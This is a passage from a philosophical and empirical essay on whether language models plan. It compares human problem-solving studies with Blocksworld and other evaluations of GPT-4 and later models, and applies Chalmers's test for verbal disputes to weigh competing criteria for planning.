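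Depth also varies with practice and with the problem. Players looked about one move further ahead after five sessions. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles in which people collected gems and had to look between one and eight steps ahead. For each kind of puzzle, the model that best matched people's first plans had exactly the depth the puzzle required. A minimum depth of five would therefore exclude people whenever a problem needed only two steps.

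People also leave out branches when they plan, and sometimes miss a better route as a result. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six states by pressing one of two buttons. Every move won or lost a fixed amount, and a sequence of eight moves could go 256 ways. Suppose one route loses 70 and then wins 140, for a total gain of 70, while another wins 20. Someone who stops imagining the first route at the loss will take the second.

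The volunteers often did stop at the large loss, which was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. Avoiding the loss of 140 cost nothing, because an equally good route always existed, but avoiding the smaller losses cost the other groups money. Huys and colleagues found no sign that those groups stopped less readily. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated tendency to stop was stronger at a large loss than elsewhere. Dislike of losing alone didn't explain this. The volunteers gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but models that also included stopping at large losses fitted their choices better.

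This is still search, because the volunteers compared routes by where they led, but they searched poorly when the best route went through a loss.

One state in the experiment also tested whether a later goal shapes an earlier step. A move from there lost 20 but let the volunteers win 140 on the next move. With at least two moves left, they took it 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the 140 and should have taken the alternative, which won 20, but they still took the losing move about 40% of the time. The drop suggests that the later reward often influenced the step, but past rewards evidently attracted people to the next state even when they could gain nothing there.

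### Experts who take the first option

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders mostly said that they had recognised the kind of fire and a suitable action had come to mind, without their comparing options. Sometimes they imagined carrying out the action before ordering it, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem.

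A commander who acts immediately on recognition fails every version of the search criterion. Commanders who first imagine the result meet the weakest version, since a bad result would have changed their order, but they still compare no alternatives. These accounts rely on memory, and the commanders may have forgotten options they considered only briefly. If the accounts are right, the criterion excludes experts on some occasions when they do their job best. Someone who holds the criterion can reasonably accept that, because good decisions don't have to be planned.

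Expertise doesn't always replace search, however. The four-in-a-row players improved partly by looking further ahead. Experienced players were also better at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to value positions, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that knowing these patterns better lets people evaluate more positions in the same time. Expertise and search can also work together. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model in which a person searches a few steps ahead and then relies on habit to judge what lies beyond.

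### Disguised problems and abandoned plans

Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on the ordinary version of Blocksworld, not the version with disguised names on which GPT-4 did so poorly. Their study therefore has no human score to compare with o1-preview's 53% on the disguised problems, and it is unclear whether 53% is poor by human standards.

Older research suggests that disguising a problem would slow people down. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon published experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs. They kept the puzzle's logical structure but changed the story, in some cases to one about monsters holding globes. Some versions took people 16 times as long as others on average. The harder stories made the rules more difficult to learn and apply, as random strings may do for a language model. Because people can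 take longer without failing, these results don't predict how many would solve a disguised block problem.

People may also search less when a problem is new. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of quick, shallow simulation with an expert model that searches about five moves deep. If the shallow model is right about beginners, a criterion that required deep search on unfamiliar problems would test people where they search least.

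Cohen and Levesque's conditions for commitment don't allow Bratman to give up his flight for a good film. If he does so anyway, catching the flight was never a persistent goal, which oddly means that by their definition he never intended to fly. Most people have abandoned a plan for a similar reason. Bratman's own account still counts them as having planned, because it treats dropping a plan on a whim as a fault in someone who had a plan.

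| Criterion | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|
| Valid plans | Some people or some occasions, depending on whether the same people keep failing |
| Unfamiliar problems | Some people, and probably more of them as the disguise gets harder |
| The goal shapes earlier steps | People on some occasions, when habit takes over |
| Search | People on some occasions, when they act on habit or recognition |
| Guarantees | All people, or only those who fail to check if checking is enough |
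| Commitment | People on some occasions, when they drop a plan without good reason |

### Are human errors only lapses?

The usual defence of people distinguishes competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. English speakers get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of memory, even though they know the grammar. Similarly, a participant who tries to pick up a covered block has just read the rule against it, and has probably lost track of where the blocks are. With paper, more time and a chance to check, the participant would presumably get it right.

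The participants already had much of this help. Valmeekam and colleagues recommended pen and paper, told people to expect the study to take 25 to 35 minutes, and paid a one-dollar bonus for a valid plan. Perhaps some participants ignored the advice about paper or didn't care about the dollar. But extra time doesn't always help. When van Opheusden and colleagues allowed 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people searched deeper with more time but didn't play any better. According to the fitted program, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

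Without independent evidence of competence, the defence could excuse any mistake. Firestone describes how psychologists get that evidence by removing the suspected obstacle. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When an experiment requires them only to look, they look longer at an object that floats unsupported, so they seem to expect it to fall. Removing the obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

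For the block problems, a researcher could tell the 11 people which action was impossible and let them try again. Valmeekam and colleagues ran this kind of test with GPT-4 but report no such test with people.

### The same allowance for machines

After a validator pointed out its errors, GPT-4 solved most of a sample of ordinary Blocksworld problems that it had initially failed. This is more evidence of competence than the study offers for the 11 people, although the validator did the checking that a person might manage alone. In his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati wrote that people sometimes correct their own wrong guesses, but that he saw no basis for assuming language models do the same. Feedback helped much less when the names were disguised, so those failures are harder to dismiss as lapses.

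Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers are careful not to infer ability from a good score or inability from a bad one when they test people, but mostly take this care only with good scores when they test language models. Their example is a test on nested sentences in which people did better than models after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

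The Blocksworld comparison was fairer in this respect, since GPT-4 also received a worked example in one version of the test. It solved 206 of the 600 problems with the example, slightly fewer than without it. Millière and Rathkopf also mention a student who can't solve a problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper. A language model can use the text it writes before answering in the same way. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with a prompt that showed GPT-4 how to write out the position of the blocks before and after every action, and it solved 214 problems.

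GPT-4 therefore still failed on ordinary block problems with two reasonable allowances, though feedback corrected most of the failures in the sample. Reasoning models later succeeded, but this doesn't prove that GPT-4 already had the ability, because their extra training may have created it.

A lapse should also tend to disappear on another attempt. Valmeekam and colleagues set GPT-4 to give the same answer every time it received the same prompt, so repeating a prompt could not have shown whether a failure was a lapse. Rewording the problem would be a better test, but a model that succeeded only with certain wordings might have a narrow ability instead of a general one that sometimes lapses.

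Comparisons can also go wrong because researchers expect too much of people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated conception of human competence. Someone who assumes that people always solve five-block problems might take o1-preview's 13 failures in 600 as proof that it can't plan, although the human participants failed far more often. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) considers two consistent ways to treat errors in tests of grammar. If both humans and models have abilities that their output doesn't fully reveal, researchers can discount some errors on both sides. If human ability is closer to human performance than many linguists assume, researchers should count human errors as well as the models'.

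*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns against holding models to standards "that humans would not meet either". Requiring guarantees is the clearest example. Someone who requires them can avoid a double standard by accepting that people don't plan in this sense either, though that would be a strange use of the word.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give machines human limits, give people the machines' limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one of his examples, an image classifier labels a picture of meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". People would never describe the picture that way, but when they had to choose from the classifier's labels, they agreed with such classifications more often than chance. A similar experiment on planning could give people a disguised block problem as plain text,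 with no paper and only one attempt.

Such tests don't always favour the machine. Firestone also describes nine image classifiers that did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither poor visual acuity nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the gap, so he concluded that the difference was real for classifiers of that kind.

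Treating humans and machines equally doesn't require machines to plan the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a general method only because it differs from ours. They would still deny that a table of memorised sums is competent at addition, since it can't handle new ones. Requiring search is consistent with both views. The Sokoban network extends several routes at once, which may be quite unlike human thought, but it comes close to meeting the search criterion, while a fire commander who acts on recognition does not.

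## Whether the dispute is only about a word

Two people can agree on everything a fire commander thought and did and still disagree about whether the commander planned. If researchers who argue about whether language models plan already agree on everything the models compute and do, they have nothing left to find out. Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over.

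David Chalmers describes a test for such cases in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He starts from an example by William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment have nothing more to investigate.

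### Banning the word

To apply the test, Chalmers bans the disputed word and any undisputed synonyms. He then looks for a sentence without those words that the two sides still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If he finds one, the dispute is at least partly about facts. Otherwise it is verbal, except in rare cases where the word is so basic that no others can express the disagreement. For example, people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he held the knife, but people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have no disagreement left once they drop "planet".

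A new disagreement counts as part of the old one if settling it either way would also settle the old one. The result applies only to the two people in the dispute, because others may use the same sentence to disagree about something else.

One suitable pair is Corrêa and colleagues, who think the question of whether language models can plan is settling, and Kambhampati and colleagues, who in 2025 described reasoning models as better generators of guesses. Besides "plan" and "planning", the ban has to cover "reasoning" and "retrieval", which the two groups would dispute for the same reasons. Without these words, they still agree on a good deal:

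- Recent models find action sequences that reach the goal far more often than the models of 2023 did.
- Most models do worse when random strings replace the meaningful names.
- Nothing guarantees that a model's answer works or that it will find one, so a separate program should check the answers.
- Much of the improvement comes from special training that follows the initial training on text.
- The models are expensive to run. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems in Kambhampati and colleagues' tests, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, while classical planners solve many problems in seconds on one processor core.

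Some of the remaining difference comes from timing, because Kambhampati and colleagues were judging earlier models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which they found brittle. Corrêa and colleagues' results support this for R1, which depended on familiar names much more than the later Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Both groups can accept these findings without changing how they use any word.

### The disagreements that survive

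The clearest remaining disagreement is about whether a model would do about as well in a domain invented after its training ended as on equally hard problems in familiar domains. Corrêa and colleagues think that strong performance across varied domains is a sign of more than memorisation, so they should expect the model to do fairly well. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "do not generalize robustly", so they should expect a sharp drop. An experiment could show who is right, and either result would give one group a reason to change its conclusion, so this disagreement passes Chalmers's test.

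The two groups also differ about what happens inside the models. A distinction that Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher Nicholas Shea helps describe this difference without the banned words. Some computations depend on particular content, as when a model has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others follow the same procedure whatever the content, as in inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". The question is whether a model works out the effects of actions with a procedure that would work for any actions. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the best models can at least manage without familiar words, while Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models have become independent of the content of their training text.

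Transformers can learn procedures of this kind. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained on short symbolic programs. It first relied on shallow shortcuts but eventually learned to trace a variable through a chain of assignments, whatever the names and values. They think it is less clear whether this result carries over to models trained on ordinary text.

The groups would also use different evidence to settle the question. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning tokens to learn its strategy, but Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that such text shows how a model reached its answer. They found that models trained to imitate search algorithms often wrote impossible steps, such as removing an item from a list that didn't contain it, and sometimes still reached the right answer.

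By Chalmers's standard, this second disagreement is only part of the original dispute. If a general procedure produced the action sequences, both groups could agree that the models plan. If a separate recipe for each domain produced them, Kambhampati and colleagues would probably say that the models don't plan, while Corrêa and colleagues could still say that the models do, because they measure success by valid plans. The groups would then agree about the mechanism and disagree only about the word.

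The two groups are closer than their conclusions suggest on whether anyone can use a model's output unchecked, since Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan. The remaining question is how often unchecked output would cause trouble, which depends heavily on the setting. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks in two ways. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote a whole plan in advance, but no combination solved more than 40% when an agent acted step by step and one impossible action ended the attempt.

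Acting step by step should have been no harder than planning everything in advance, because Miró López-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent allowed enough calls can read the task, work out the whole plan as before and then carry it out. Their agents could also check the state of the world at any time, but they changed it far more often than they checked it. The study nearly follows Chalmers's advice, because it replaces claims such as "the agent tracks constraints" with facts that a program can verify, such as whether each action was possible when the agent took it.

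Chalmers's second method, for any disagreement that remains, is to give each meaning its own number. Let planning₁ mean finding valid plans for most problems in a varied test, and planning₂ mean working out plans from the rules of any domain. Both groups could accept that Gemini 3.1 Pro does planning₁ and that its scores don't establish that it does planning₂. Chalmers thinks little depends on which of these is *really* planning, except where the use of a word is itself important, as in a contract. He would instead ask what purpose the concept has to serve, and what can serve it.

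### Could some uses of the word be mistaken?

In 1818 a jury in Manhattan had to decide whether a whale is a fish, because there was a tax on fish oil. Vermeulen, in a doctoral thesis on how much words matter in philosophy, uses the case to explain the philosopher Theodore Sider's view that the world has divisions of its own, and that words tend to refer to them even when people apply the words inconsistently. On this view, people who called whales fish were talking about the biological group all along, and were wrong about whales rather than just using a different definition of "fish".

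"Planning" might work the same way if it names a real kind of process. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* explains that some categories support predictions and explanations because their members share a cluster of properties. The category of round, green things does not support them, because nothing else unites its members, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts this idea of clusters with the stricter view that every member of a kind must have the same essential property.

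If systems that predict consequences and choose by them also tend to cope with new problems, benefit from extra time and adjust when the rules change, then we could expect those abilities in any system where we found that process. Saying that an answer table plans because its plans are valid would then be a mistake like calling a whale a fish.

There is some evidence for such a cluster. The Sokoban networks succeed on new levels, benefit from extra time, and form internal plans that guide their moves. Other systems have only some of the properties in the cluster. The fixed block procedure solves new problems but gains nothing from extra time, and an agent with a successor representation adjusts to a new reward but not to a closed route. These exceptions do not rule out a cluster, but the best evidence for one comes from networks that play a single game, so it is too early to call planning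 a kind in this sense.

The word "planning" might also cover several kinds of thing. Looking ahead and keeping to a decision have different effects, and an agent can do either without the other. Paul Griffiths argued that the states people call emotions are too varied for a single scientific theory, and the same could be true of planning.

Vermeulen prefers a more practical view, on which people can revise a word to suit their purposes. The two sides in the whale case could have spoken of "biological fish" and "legal fish". Vermeulen thinks such a dispute can be verbal without being pointless, because it settles what a wider debate is about. If researchers ban the word "planning", readers may no longer see which debate a result belongs to. Researchers who write "latent planning" avoid this problem by keeping the familiar word and narrowing its meaning.

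### Planning as a matter of degree

Whether a system plans may also need more than a yes or no answer. Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Leonard Dung's proposal that agency has several dimensions. On his account, language models pursue objectives but score low on autonomy and on their power to affect the world directly. Planning can be divided into dimensions in a similar way.

| Dimension | A system that scores low | A system that scores high |
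|---|---|---|
| How far ahead it looks | Language models at four-in-a-row, mostly one move | Leela's chess network, at least to the third move in hard puzzles |
| How many alternatives it compares | The fixed block procedure, none | Breadth-first search, every reachable state if necessary |
| How wide a range of problems it handles | The fixed block procedure, one domain | A classical planner, any domain in its formal language |
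| How often its plans are valid | GPT-4, about a third of small block problems | Breadth-first search, every plan it returns |
| How firmly it keeps to a plan | Language-model agents with long plans for household tasks | Shakey with its execution monitor |

The strongest evidence that one score isn't enough comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested 11 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They compared several statistical explanations of which questions the models got right. The one they preferred multiplies two chances of success:

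P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Each θ is the model's level on one ability, and each b is how much of that ability the question demands. Suppose a model exceeds the demand by 2 when judging single actions but falls short by 1 when judging what is reachable. Its chance of a correct answer is 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24. Raising the first ability by another 2 increases the chance only to 0.26. If the abilities were additive, the same improvement would raise the chance from 0.73 to 0.95.

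The additive version predicted the models' answers barely better than a version with a single ability. The multiplicative version predicted 86.1% of held-out results correctly, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability version. That gain is small, but the multiplicative version also did better on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity. So for models like these, an average score can hide a weakness that strength elsewhere cannot make up for. Much larger models may behave differently.

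Treating planning as a set of dimensions also separates whether a system plans from how well it plans. This makes it easy to describe a result from Nainani and colleagues' experiments, in which a small model sometimes planned towards a wrong answer. The result is awkward for anyone who counts a system as planning only if its plans are valid.

The approach has limits. Soundness is all or nothing, since a planner that returns even one invalid plan is not sound, however reliable it is otherwise. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to choose cut-offs. Someone also has to decide which dimensions to list. One of the original disagreements is whether keeping to a plan is part of planning, and listing it as a dimension doesn't resolve that.

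### What would make a criterion principled

To be more than a preference about a word, a criterion should help explain why a system succeeds, and it should predict how the system will do on other tasks. It should also apply to people and machines in the same way.

A definition of planning must also be testable. Millière and Buckner mention an account of reasoning on which a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. This account may be right about people, but if language models have no beliefs, they can't reason in this sense, whatever the results of tests on them.

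Finally, people should not choose a criterion because of the verdict it gives. Motives are hard to establish, but it helps to know whether they stated the criterion before they saw the results, and whether they accept what it implies about systems in which they have no stake, such as a raven or the STRIPS planner.

| Criterion | Explains success | Predicts performance elsewhere | Same terms for people and machines | Testable | Independent of the verdict |
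|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | No | On similar problems | Yes | Yes | If the pass mark comes first |
| Unfamiliar problems | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | If "unfamiliar" has a fixed meaning |
| Goal shapes earlier steps | For particular steps | Little | Yes | With access to activations | Yes |
| Search | Yes | Probably | Yes | With difficulty | If the holder picks a version first |
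| Guarantees | For programs with proofs | If the rules are accurate | In practice, no | By proof | If it also excludes STRIPS |
| Commitment | Only success in carrying plans out | Over time | Yes | Partly | Yes |

If planning just means producing valid plans, then saying that a system plans doesn't explain why its plans are valid. Bohnet and colleagues accept that scores on standard tests prove that models can plan, but add that the scores "often obscure how these models reason". A score in one domain is also a poor guide to scores in others, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in Spanner and Rovers show. Still, this criterion is the easiest to test, and it suits a buyer who has a validator and knows which problems will come up.

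For a user whose problems keep changing, success on unfamiliar problems is the best guide because it comes closest to measuring how well a model will handle new ones. Such success rules out stored answers but doesn't show how the model solved the problems. Outsiders can rarely tell which problems are unfamiliar to a model because they don't know what it was trained on, and it can be just as hard to know which puzzles a person has seen. If a critic calls a problem familiar as soon as a model solves it, no model can pass. Researchers can prevent this by defining "unfamiliar" before the test.

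The requirement that the goal shape earlier steps can explain small choices, such as why a model wrote "an" or began a program with a certain variable. Nainani and colleagues call their version "falsifiable", which is fair, since their tests can come out either way. An experimenter can also test people by changing the goal and seeing whether the earlier steps change. But a model that chooses "an" to suit "accountant" may be very bad at block problems. The criterion is most useful to researchers who want to find out what a model is aiming to write before it writes it.

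The search criterion does best overall, in the version that requires a system to judge alternatives by their consequences. It explains how a system can handle interfering subgoals when it has no ready-made rule. It also leads to predictions, such as that extra time should help on hard problems. It excludes the fire commander who acts on recognition, but its supporters can accept that. The main risk is that someone could look inside a system first and then pick whichever version of the criterion gives the answer they want. The criterion is most useful to scientists who want to explain how a system solves problems or to compare it with an animal.

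A proof of soundness shows why a program's plans are valid and, if the rules are accurate, applies to its future plans too. But people can't meet this standard, so anyone who thinks people plan can't make it a condition of planning. It works better as a requirement for particular jobs, such as shutting down a chemical plant, where an invalid plan could be disastrous.

Commitment explains why a system carries out a plan and why others can rely on that plan, but not how the system finds it. Bratman developed the idea for people, decades before language models, so he can't have chosen it to include or exclude them. Commitment is harder to test, because existing scoring methods are poor at distinguishing sensible revision from forgetting. The criterion matters most to people who have to coordinate their work with an agent's over days or weeks.
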